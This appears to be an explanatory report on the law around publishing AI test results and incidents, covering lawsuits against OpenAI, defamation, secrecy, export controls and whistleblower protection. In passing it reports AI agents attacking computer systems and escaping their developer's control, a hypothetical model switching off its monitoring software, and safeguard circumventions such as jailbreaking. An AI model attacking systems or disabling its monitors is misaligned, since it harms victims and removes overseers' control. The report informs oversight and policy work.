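Incidents involving OpenAI's agents raise fewer privacy problems, because the logs mostly record the agents attacking computer systems. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the Hugging Face attack and similar episodes, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance.

According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is the suit's main addition to the public record. That is more cases than the company had disclosed publicly or outsiders had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The figure comes from OpenAI's own reporting and does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks, as IBTimes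 UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out. The article also puts the number of agents in the Hugging Face attack at about 700 and says the complaint alleges that OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June.

The complaint also shows how little information a state can get from a company before it sues. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that OpenAI told KQED it had briefed his office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the one involving Hugging Face.

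No court has yet ruled on these allegations. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and other nonprofits sued five AI companies the same month. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists further incidents, including a false report to Philadelphia police. It cites press reports for these incidents, so it adds less than Bonta's complaint, which draws on his investigation.

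Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told KQED that discovery could produce a fuller account of what happened. OpenAI would probably seek a protective order, so the public would learn mainly what the parties file with major motions or present at trial. If the case settles first, the list behind the figure of 80 may never become public.

### Defamation

California law protects statements in court filings from defamation claims, and it also protects fair and true press reports of those filings, so a reporter can safely repeat a figure that Bonta alleges in one. A researcher who reaches the same figure independently does not have this protection.

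In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or seriously doubted its truth. A leading AI company would probably count as a public figure in a dispute about its safety. On matters of public concern, the company must normally also prove that the statement was false. An engineer named in a log is more likely to be a private individual, who may need to show only carelessness.

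In *Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984), Bose sued over a magazine review that said instruments heard through its loudspeaker seemed to wander "about the room". The Supreme Court held that an inaccurate description of what the magazine's testers had heard did not prove a knowing falsehood. A red team that makes an honest mistake in describing a model's behaviour could rely on the same reasoning.

Wrong attribution is a greater danger for people who investigate AI agents. The researchers who linked the RubyGems attack to OpenAI relied partly on package names, which another person could have chosen. If they had been wrong, OpenAI would have had to prove under US law that the researchers seriously doubted their conclusion. In England, the researchers would have had to prove the statement true or show that they reasonably believed publishing it was in the public interest. A company suing there must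 first show that the statement caused, or was likely to cause, serious financial loss.

Repeating a defamatory claim can be as unlawful as making it, which is a problem for incident databases. The AI Incident Database, which collects press reports of harm from AI, labels the companies and victims it lists as "alleged". The word helps show that the editors have not confirmed the claim, but it does not by itself make an accusation legally safe to publish. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects a website from liability for text that others supply, but not for summaries that its own editors write.

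### Laws against abusive suits

Legal costs can silence a small publisher even when the claim against it is weak. California's law on strategic lawsuits against public participation, or SLAPPs, lets a defendant ask the judge to strike out a claim over speech on a public issue. The plaintiff must then show that it will probably win. The exchange of evidence normally stops while the judge decides, and a plaintiff that loses the motion pays the defendant's legal fees. The Center for Countering Digital Hate used this law to defeat X's suit. The law does not apply to enforcement actions by the attorney general, so OpenAI cannot use it against Bonta. Many other states have similar laws, but there is no federal one.

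Anti-SLAPP laws offer less protection against subpoenas to people who are not being sued. In 2025 OpenAI, then in litigation with Elon Musk, subpoenaed Encode, a group that had helped draft SB 53, to look for links to Musk. Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, said that a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a demand for his messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Calvin replied that Musk did not fund Encode and that Encode had objected to the subpoena instead of handing over the messages, according to a quotation in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*. Anyone who publishes what insiders tell them could face a similar demand.

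The EU adopted a directive against abusive suits in 2024 and gave member states until 7 May 2026 to implement it. Courts must be able to dismiss manifestly unfounded claims early, require the claimant to provide security for costs, and penalise abusive claimants. Member states must also refuse to enforce judgments from abusive suits brought outside the EU, which would help a researcher in Berlin sued by an American company in a US court. The directive covers only civil cases with a cross-border element, so it may not help if both sides and all the relevant facts are in one country.

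### Redaction that preserves the evidence

The public interest is strongest in what the model wrote, what the company's monitors detected and what the company then did. A publisher can often keep this material and remove what a user revealed about other people. Those details raise the strongest privacy concerns, since the people described have not agreed to anything. Chatbots repeat what users tell them, so the model's replies need editing as well.

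Good redaction replaces names with consistent labels such as "Friend A", so readers can still follow the events. It makes details less precise where possible, for instance by giving a region instead of a town. It keeps the order and timing of the messages and marks each cut with its length and the reason. In cases of suicide, editors should leave out details of the method, which could endanger vulnerable readers. Before publication, someone who did not do the editing should try to identify the people in the log.

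Technical mistakes can undo redaction. In 2019 lawyers for Paul Manafort, President Trump's former campaign chairman, filed a document with black boxes over sensitive passages, and reporters recovered the text by copying and pasting it.

Readers of a redacted document cannot be sure whether the editor cut the passages that mattered most. An independent reader, such as a judge or an expert whom both sides accept, could compare it with the original and state whether the cuts changed the meaning. In the Raine case, a redacted transcript checked this way would let the public see whether the warnings interrupted the harmful replies or merely appeared among them. It would also avoid publishing in full what Adam said about other people.

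## National security secrecy and dangerous technical detail

Removing names from a log protects the people in it, but some test results are dangerous even without names. A red-team finding may show how to get a model to help build a weapon or break into a network. In the United States, whether such a finding can become a state secret usually depends on who ran the test and whose information went into it.

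### Ordinary classification

American officials classify information under an executive order, not a statute. The order, which President Obama signed in 2009, lets them classify only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls, and only if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security. They may not classify a document to hide a violation of law or to avoid embarrassment.

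Officials therefore cannot classify a company's results in this way when it tests its own model with its own questions, however alarming those results are. They can if the company works under a government contract, uses a classified set of questions or receives its score from a government laboratory. An engineer who learns a classified score cannot publish it, but a colleague who independently gets the same score using their own questions can.

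Classification mainly binds people with a security clearance, who sign a lifelong promise of secrecy. Courts enforce that promise strictly. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take his earnings from the book, although the government did not argue that it contained classified information.

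Under the Espionage Act, disclosing information relating to the national defence can carry up to ten years in prison. The Act also covers people without clearance who pass on leaked information. The US government has never convicted a newspaper of publishing secrets, but in 2024 Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, pleaded guilty to conspiring with a source to obtain and disclose them. An official who leaked an AI test score would run a large legal risk, while a reporter who published it would run a small one.

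### Restricted nuclear data

Nuclear information is the main exception to the rule that officials can classify only the government's own information. The Atomic Energy Act defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the nuclear material they need, and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. The definition does not depend on who produced the data.

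Lawyers call such information "born secret" or "born classified". Goodale (1979) pointed out in *‘Born Classified’* that under this theory the government need not show that anyone ever classified the information or leaked it. Anyone who discloses Restricted Data with reason to believe that it will injure the United States or help a foreign nation faces up to ten years in prison, and the government can ask a court for an injunction.

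A language model can combine scattered public facts into an account of how a nuclear weapon works. If the account were accurate, the government could argue that it was Restricted Data from the moment the model wrote it, even if neither the user nor the developer had ever seen a secret document. No court has ruled on that argument in a case involving an AI system.

Testing is also difficult because it takes people with security clearances to judge whether the model's answers are correct. Anthropic has therefore worked since 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. In the safety documents for its 2025 models, Anthropic said it did not publish the results of the agency's tests and had itself received only high-level metrics and guidance.

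In August 2025 Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration announced a classifier, software that flags worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. They built it from a list of warning signs that the agency could share with staff who had no clearance. Anthropic reported that the classifier was about 96% accurate in early tests on invented conversations. Anthropic did not report how much help its models could have given without the classifier.

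An outside researcher who posts a chatbot's answers about weapon design takes a risk that is hard to measure, because the researcher cannot tell whether the answers are correct. Reporting how often the chatbot refused carries almost no risk.

### The Progressive case

In 1979 the US government used the Atomic Energy Act to stop *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Wisconsin, from publishing "The H-Bomb Secret", in which the freelance writer Howard Morland explained how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had used only unclassified sources. The magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, wanted to show that secrecy did not make the country safe. A federal judge, Robert Warren, temporarily barred publication on 9 March and issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March.

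In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Warren (1979) doubted that Morland's article was a do-it-yourself guide to the hydrogen bomb, since building one takes a large industry and many skilled scientists, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. The magazine argued that the facts were already public. Warren answered that Morland had needed expertise to pick out the relevant facts and put them together, and that some of the concepts had not appeared in public.

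The judge relied mainly on a comparison of the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". Only the first mistake could be corrected later. He also saw "no plausible reason" why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers, which were historical and which no specific statute had barred the newspapers from printing.

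According to *U.S. v. The Progressive*, the injunction covered only information in the article that the Secretary of Energy designated as Restricted Data, but the magazine kept fighting to publish the full text.

In June the defendants showed that the government had declassified two secret reports by mistake and left them on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for several years. Both sides agreed that one contained all three concepts the government regarded as the essential secret. Warren still refused to lift the injunction. In his June opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), he held that an official's error had not put the reports in the public domain. He dismissed recent press articles on the subject as speculation that lacked Morland's accuracy and detail.

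The case collapsed because Warren's order could not stop other people from revealing the secret. Physicists at the Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn, listing published sources that revealed it. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then disclosed the secret itself in another letter to a senator. One newspaper published it and several others threatened to, according to MTSU's encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. The government dropped the case, an appeals court vacated the injunction, and the article appeared in November. No higher court ruled on Warren's reasoning.

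### Could a judge block an AI test result?

The government would have its strongest case for a prior restraint if a red-team report reproduced a model's accurate answers about nuclear weapons, because the Atomic Energy Act restricts the disclosure of nuclear weapons data. When Judge Robert Warren barred The Progressive from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb in 1979, he called the existence of a specific statute the "most vital difference" between that case and the Pentagon Papers. Congress has passed no equivalent statute for biology, chemistry or hacking. Warren said he would have granted the injunction even without the statute, but other judges need not agree. Without a statute, the government would have to prove direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

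Even under Warren's reasoning, most test results would not be restrained. He restrained technical passages because he thought the public debate did not need them. Voters do need to know, for example, that a model gave accurate weapons advice in 30 of 100 trials, and that figure would be of very little help to a bomb-maker.

An injunction would also work badly against findings about a publicly available model, since other testers can repeat the experiment. The government's best answer is Warren's June opinion, which treated guesses very differently from reliable accounts. A chatbot's description of a weapon may be wrong, so it is of limited use to someone who cannot check it. An expert who publishes the description and confirms that it is correct removes that doubt. A judge might therefore restrain a report that identifies the chatbot's correct answers, even if anyone could get the same answers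 from the chatbot.

### The classified benchmark of June 2026

For hacking, the government has relied on secrecy in its own testing. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to develop "a classified benchmarking process" to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to chosen "trusted partners". The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence for publishing or releasing a model.

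The order only partly settles what developers and testers may say about the results. Officials are to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the government's access is subject to nondisclosure requirements. The details are in a separate framework, which the White House decided to show only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Companies can evidently say they took part, because OpenAI's Sam Altman said publicly that the company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". But CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the companies nor the government has to release the results or even confirm that a review took place.

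The order does not classify tests run by developers or outside researchers, so both can still publish their results. But according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, the threshold and the benchmarks are classified, so readers cannot compare those results with the government's standard.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. The group complained that the executive branch was choosing which products companies could release, with no oversight from Congress or the public (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* quoted a White House spokesperson as saying that the fact that something is unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it.

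Marcus (2026) showed in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the first release was 132 pages, nearly all redacted. On 30 October the government withheld another 30 records in full, including the seven-page framework. It did so despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

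According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), officials withheld the framework itself by citing national security, a cybersecurity statute and the confidentiality of internal deliberations. The national security exemption applies only to properly classified material, and Constantin had reported in August that the framework was unclassified. It may have been classified later, because the rules let officials classify a document after someone requests it, as long as a senior official takes part in the decision. Most of the other records identify trusted partners, and the government withheld them partly as confidential business information. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds.

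Secrecy also spread to tests that had been public. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for NIST, had published its findings on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In June, officials including the national cyber director told CAISI to stop issuing reports, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which drew on The Wall Street Journal. Republican senator Ted Budd objected in a letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's role but wanted CAISI to keep publishing where possible, because its DeepSeek reports had helped businesses avoid unsafe models.

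### Export controls on findings

The US Export Administration Regulations cover information as well as goods. They define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and sharing it with a foreign colleague inside the United States can count as an export. Detailed instructions for making a controlled item might qualify as technology, but most red-team findings would not, because they describe how a model behaves.

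The regulations exempt unclassified information already available to the public without limits on further distribution, and they let authors send manuscripts to foreign editors for publication. They also exempt fundamental research, meaning work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, provided the researchers have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons.

Testers invited by a developer may fall outside the fundamental research exemption from export controls. They can keep the exemption if their contract lets the developer check a paper only for the developer's confidential information or for patentable ideas, but they would probably lose it if the developer can veto the paper. A team without the exemption might need a licence to share its unpublished notes on controlled technology with a foreign member.

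Courts have resisted attempts to require a licence for publication. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that export rules requiring a licence to post encryption source code were an unconstitutional prior restraint on Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. Working files are easier to restrict than descriptions. In 2016 another appeals court declined to protect a company during its lawsuit over posting files for 3D-printing gun parts.

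In June 2026 the government applied export controls to AI models instead of to findings about them. Amazon's chief executive had reportedly told the Treasury Secretary about a way round the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5. According to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the administration then imposed controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide because it could not single out foreign users. While the models were withdrawn, researchers were still free to describe the flaw but lacked the public access needed to test it. The Commerce Department rescinded the controls on 30 June.

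European export rules can apply to research findings. In 2012 the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending an American journal his paper on how bird flu could spread between mammals. EU law exempts basic research, but a Dutch court held in 2013 that his work did not qualify. An appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, so a European laboratory that tests whether AI models can help with such research still cannot be sure that the exemption covers its findings.

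### China's rules on software flaws

China directly restricts the publication of vulnerabilities. Since September 2021, people who find a flaw in a "network product", which includes software, have generally had to wait until the maker offers a fix before publishing it. If they think earlier publication is necessary, they must assess it jointly with the maker and report to two ministries. They may not exaggerate the danger, publish tools for exploiting the flaw, or give unpublished details to any foreign organisation or person except the maker. Makers must report flaws to the industry ministry within two days.

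In December 2021, the ministry suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told it about a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging program. An Alibaba Cloud engineer had reported the flaw to the American foundation that maintains Log4j, which the rules allowed.

The rules predate ChatGPT and do not mention AI models. They would clearly cover a bug that exposes users' conversations, but probably not a model's bias or dishonesty. A researcher in Shanghai who found such a bug in an American chatbot could warn the developer, but not METR or a foreign newspaper. American researchers also often wait for a fix before publishing, though usually because of professional custom or a bug bounty's terms.

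Delaying publication until a fix exists protects users from attack. The ban on telling foreigners is harder to defend that way, because it also keeps foreign security teams from preparing. Researchers for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reported in 2023 that the ministry passed information about flaws to bodies connected with state security, which could exploit them before anyone else knew.

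### British government testers

Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, is part of a government department, so its staff are Crown servants under the Official Secrets Act 1989. The act makes it a crime for Crown servants and government contractors to make unauthorised, damaging disclosures about defence, security, intelligence or international relations. It also covers information whose release would probably lead to an offence, which could include a working method for getting a model to help with a crime. If the information came in confidence from another state, such as an American agency's test results, a court may infer the damage from that fact alone.

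The maximum sentence under the UK's Official Secrets Act 1989 is two years in prison. In 2002 the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that former intelligence officers charged under the act cannot argue in their defence that they acted in the public interest. A journalist who publishes leaked material can also be guilty if the disclosure is damaging and the journalist has reason to know it. The act does not bind private testers who have no government contract, or a developer's own employees. The National Security Act 2023 replaced the older Official Secrets Acts, which dealt with spying, and allows a life sentence for the most serious disclosures that benefit a foreign power.

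American secrecy may also affect the institute. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders do not know whether the unpublished American framework prevents developers from sharing their models with foreign governments.

### Conclusions without methods

Many people who want test results published still accept that some details should stay secret. In the *Progressive* case, the Federation of American Scientists did not fully support either side. It foresaw that a technology such as genetic engineering might one day produce means of destruction whose details nobody should publish, while also raising policy questions that badly needed public discussion. It hoped the parties could settle such conflicts out of court.

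The usual compromise is to publish the conclusion and leave out the method. In December 2011 an American advisory board recommended this for Fouchier's paper and a similar one by another team. An AI developer can likewise report that a model gives dangerous advice without publishing the prompts or the advice.

As with METR's redacted reviews, outsiders cannot check the conclusion. The advisory board changed its mind in March 2012 and supported publishing revised papers, partly because the details could help scientists watch for dangerous strains in nature and because there was no workable way to send the details only to people who needed them.

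The result of an AI test can depend on the method, so readers cannot tell what a result means if the method is withheld. Officials could announce that a model gives no significant help with hacking after testing it thoroughly, after making a few weak attempts to get past its refusals, or after setting the threshold so high that hardly any model could reach it.

Under the June order, the NSA plays a leading role in setting the standard and makes the final decision about who meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves no outsider to catch errors. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* adds that people cannot easily contest a decision when they cannot see its basis. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer, warned in an email quoted by Marcus that secret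 criteria invite corruption and avoidable mistakes.

The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, assess the classified standards. They already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and they take no money from the developers they would judge. Their review would catch technical errors, but the centres depend on the Defense Department for work, and the public would still have to trust people whose reasoning it could not read.

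Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests, withheld much less when it published DualChem, a chemistry test, in October 2026. It developed the test with CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI. The 600 questions cover chemistry that people could use for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tried the test on about 30 leading models, which answered roughly half of the questions correctly, while the best reached about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. Scale kept the test data private, partly so that developers could not train their models on it.

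Readers of the DualChem results cannot judge each question, but they know what the test measures, how long it is and how the models scored. This information does little to help a would-be poisoner, and it lets other chemists build a comparable test and see whether they get similar results. Nobody can do that with the government's hacking benchmark. The case for secrecy is therefore much stronger for the questions and dangerous answers than for a test's design, the number of attempts and the testers' doubts.

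Sometimes publishing a score is dangerous, because attackers can use it to choose a model. In 2024 the British institute published results for five models under colour names, so readers learned that some models had expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology but not which ones. If a developer can fix the weakness, testers can name the model afterwards, as security researchers do with software. If the weights are already public, no fix will reach every copy. Naming the model then helps attackers choose it, but withholding the name leaves defenders without a warning.

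## Whom a whistleblower may tell under current law

Whistleblower law forbids retaliation only for certain disclosures. In the United States, it protects many reports to officials but almost none to journalists. Independent testers can decide how much of a dangerous result to publish, but employees who do the same may lose their jobs.

### Three conditions for protection

Every whistleblower law sets out whom it covers, what they may report and who may receive the report. A disclosure has to meet all three conditions to be protected.

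The engineer in the trade secret example knows that a model switched off its monitoring software in 31 of 200 trials, and that executives released it to hospitals anyway. A whistleblower law might cover employees but not contractors, or protect reports of crimes but not of dangers that break no law. Even if the engineer and the subject both qualify, the law may protect a report to the attorney general but not the same report to a newspaper. The list of recipients therefore matters most for disclosures to the press, because a law that leaves out journalists does not protect such a disclosure even if the danger is serious and the report is true.

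Lawmakers have reasons to restrict whom a whistleblower may tell. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* points out that if a law protected every disclosure, a developer could get a rival's secrets by hiring one well-placed employee. Such a law might also protect someone who published details that help criminals or foreign powers. Politics and Rights Review's *Whistleblower Protection Should Follow the Warning* (2026) argues instead that protection should depend on the warning rather than the channel used.

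When the law restricts whom a whistleblower may tell, officials may fail to act on a report without anyone outside government knowing. California exempts AI employees' reports under SB 53 from public-records requests, according to a bill summary republished by the law firm Sidley Austin. From 2027 the state's attorney general must report on them each year, but only in anonymised and aggregated form.

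### California's rule for AI safety staff

SB 53 added section 1107.1 to California's Labor Code, with effect from 1 January 2026. Under the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), a frontier developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for giving information to:

- the Attorney General;
- a federal authority;
- a person with authority over the employee;
- another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem.

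Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A red-team member would normally qualify, but a salesperson who heard about a test result or a contractor who ran the test would not. It is unclear from the text whether an engineer who trains models and comes across a danger by accident is responsible for managing that risk.

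The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows one of two things. The first is that the developer is putting public health or safety in "specific and substantial danger" because of a catastrophic risk, which under SB 53 means a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that encourages one teenager to harm himself falls far below that threshold. The definition also excludes lawful federal government activity, so an employee who fears an accident in a lawful military use of the model cannot rely on this ground.

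The other subject a covered employee can report is a violation of SB 53's own rules on transparency and incident reporting, for which there is no minimum number of casualties. For example, an employee can report a developer for publishing a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or failing to report a critical safety incident, even if nobody is in immediate danger.

Section 1107.1 also bars a frontier developer from making or enforcing an agreement that prevents these reports. An NDA that forbids an employee to talk to a reporter remains as enforceable as it was before. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026) overstates the provision by describing it as a ban on agreements that would stop employees from speaking publicly.

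Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates and share reports with directors and officers every quarter, except with any director or officer accused in the report. Covered employees may also use the state attorney general's whistleblower hotline.

The rules on proof favour the employee. If a red-teamer is dismissed three weeks after making a report to the attorney general, they have to show that the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much stricter standard, that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons.

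A judge can also grant a temporary injunction, for example to halt a dismissal while the case continues, if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. The judge must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees, and an appeal does not suspend the order. Without an injunction, a dismissed employee could go years without a salary before a verdict.

Section 1107.1 is less clear about what an employee who wins a case receives. It mentions legal fees but not lost pay or compensation for distress. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, expects litigation over that gap and notes that the law does not void arbitration agreements, which keep disputes out of open court. She adds that California courts already allow claims for dismissals that violate public policy, and the section leaves other remedies in place.

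Luskin also finds it unclear whether "the Attorney General" means California's or the federal one, and whether a member of Congress is a "federal authority". The first question matters little, because California's attorney general runs the hotline that the section mentions and the US Attorney General is a federal authority in any case. The question about Congress is more serious, because an employee who tells a member of Congress may lose all protection under the section if members don't count as a federal authority.

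### Other employees in California

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code covers public and private employees in any job. According to Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5*, they may report to a government or law enforcement agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate. They may also testify before a public body conducting an inquiry. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the information discloses a violation of a statute, rule or regulation.

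A danger that involves no breach of the law therefore falls outside section 1102.5. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a company whose tests show that a model, with a little jailbreaking (getting round its safeguards), gives very effective help with biological weapons. If the company releases the model anyway and breaks no rule by doing so, section 1102.5 does not protect an employee who warns the government. Section 1107.1 could now protect a covered employee, but not a colleague in another department.

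SB 53 helps those colleagues indirectly, because it created new legal duties and section 1102.5 lets any employee report a breach of them. Section 1107.1 expressly preserves that right for employees it does not cover. A salesperson who learns that the company has hidden a reportable incident can tell the attorney general, but could not report the underlying danger on its own.

In 2023, the California Supreme Court held that section 1102.5 protects a report even if the employer already knows of the violation. The case involved a nightclub bartender who complained to the owner about unpaid wages. An engineer who confronts the executives who approved a release can rely on that ruling if the release broke a law.

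### The late changes to SB 53

Early drafts of SB 53 would have protected any employee, contractor, board member or officer. Amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 restricted protection to employees in safety roles and narrowed what they could report, according to the San Francisco Public Press. In June 2025, California's panel of AI experts had recommended that the law also cover contractors and third parties. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, had backed an early draft and called the narrowing "concerning".

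Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise by arguing that if too many people could claim protection, more of them would use it unfairly against the companies. Encode wanted to protect the public while taking seriously the developers' concerns about trade secrets. The list of recipients weakens this defence, since the final law protects nobody who gives secrets to a rival or a newspaper. Extending protection to contractors would mainly have let more people go to the attorney general.

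Senator Wiener said SB 53 was the first law he knew of to protect reports about safety practices that break no law. San Francisco Public Press countered that federal laws on aviation, cars and railways had done so for years, and had covered contractors too.

SB 53's clause on reportable dangers covers a risk that has not yet materialised. Wiener's view that the protection applies "before or after" harm therefore fits the text better than the newsroom's conclusion that the law does not protect most warnings given before harm occurs. The newsroom confused this clause with the list of critical safety incidents. Three of the four kinds of incident require harm, but the list helps define whose job qualifies for protection, not what the person may report. Wiener's critics have a stronger objection about the size of the danger, because Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy is right that few employees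 can estimate a death toll in advance. "Reasonable cause to believe" is a lower standard than the proof she describes, but an employee still has to risk a job on how a judge will apply it.

### Federal laws against investor fraud

No general federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers, and Congress has not passed one for AI. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act was still pending in early November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). AI employees therefore depend largely on two securities laws.

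The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, or a breach of SEC rules. As with Rule 21F-17, a report about a dangerous model is protected only if the company has also misled investors about it.

The act lists three kinds of recipient: federal regulatory or law enforcement agencies, members and committees of Congress, and supervisors or others at the company with power to investigate. In 2007 two Boeing auditors, Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann, went beyond this list. They had complained to managers about pressure to approve the company's computer controls. Neumann then spoke to a reporter from the *Seattle Post-Intelligencer*, and Tides sent her internal emails and documents. After the newspaper published its story, Boeing traced the leaks and dismissed both men.

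The auditors argued that they had "caused information to be provided" to a listed recipient, because a news story can prompt Congress or a regulator to act. In *Nicholas Tides, et al v. The Boeing Company*, Silverman (2011), writing for the Ninth Circuit, rejected this argument because it would protect almost any leak to anyone. He noted that Congress had limited protection to reports made to people "authorized or required to act on the information". The act could have protected the men's earlier complaints to managers, but those complaints did not save their jobs because Boeing's dismissal letters cited the leaks.

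The ruling binds federal trial courts in California. It left open the narrow question of whether another clause of the act, on assisting in legal proceedings about fraud, might ever cover a disclosure to the media.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers more generous remedies, including double back pay and the right to sue directly in federal court, but only to people who report to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice-president at the property company Digital Realty, reported suspected violations to senior management and lost his job before he had contacted the SEC. In 2018 the Supreme Court held unanimously that Dodd-Frank did not protect him, because the act defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC (Vanatko 2018, *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections*).

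The decision penalises employees who give their company a chance to fix the problem first. About 80% of SEC whistleblower award recipients in 2016 had reported internally before going to the commission. An AI employee who suspects securities fraud is safer writing to the SEC before telling a manager, or at the same time. Rule 21F-17 bars the company from using an NDA to prevent that.

### Federal employees and the press

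Congress gave most federal civil servants much wider protection. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers "any disclosure" that an employee reasonably believes shows a breach of law, gross mismanagement or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It does not limit who may receive the disclosure, so courts have applied it to leaks to the press. It excludes classified information and information that a statute specifically forbids employees to disclose.

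Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter in 2003 that the government was cutting marshals from overnight flights despite a warning about hijackings. The government fired him for revealing sensitive security information. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for MacLean because an agency regulation, but no statute, specifically prohibited his disclosure.

In a recent case, a technologist at the Department of Veterans Affairs tested an AI tool that was supposed to speed up disability claims. He analyzed 716,000 claims and found that the tool slowed them by five days on average, and by nine weeks in complicated cases. He told his supervisor, published a blog post that the department had approved, and later went to the chief technology officer. The department ended his appointment in July 2021, around the time it withdrew the tool.

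A federal appeals court revived a Department of Veterans Affairs whistleblower's claim on 22 September 2026, according to *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool* (Santiago, 2026). The court held that he had alleged gross mismanagement in enough detail for the case to proceed, but it has not decided whether the department retaliated against him. A private company's employee who published the same information would usually have had no federal claim.

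The act does not protect some of the officials who know most about advanced models. It excludes the National Security Agency, which runs the classified tests of AI hacking skills. A civil servant who tests models at NIST has protection, but might lose it by revealing a developer's trade secrets, which a federal criminal statute forbids officials to disclose.

### New York and Illinois

On 17 September 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, called on AI workers to report dangerous or potentially unlawful conduct (Gurrieri, 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). Her office directed them to a secure online portal and promised confidentiality. Two months later James set up a unit to enforce AI safety laws (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit*).

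The portal gives people a place to report, but neither it nor New York's RAISE Act provides new protection from dismissal. Whistleblower Network News described employee protections in an early version of the bill, but San Francisco Public Press reports that the state will rely on its existing law.

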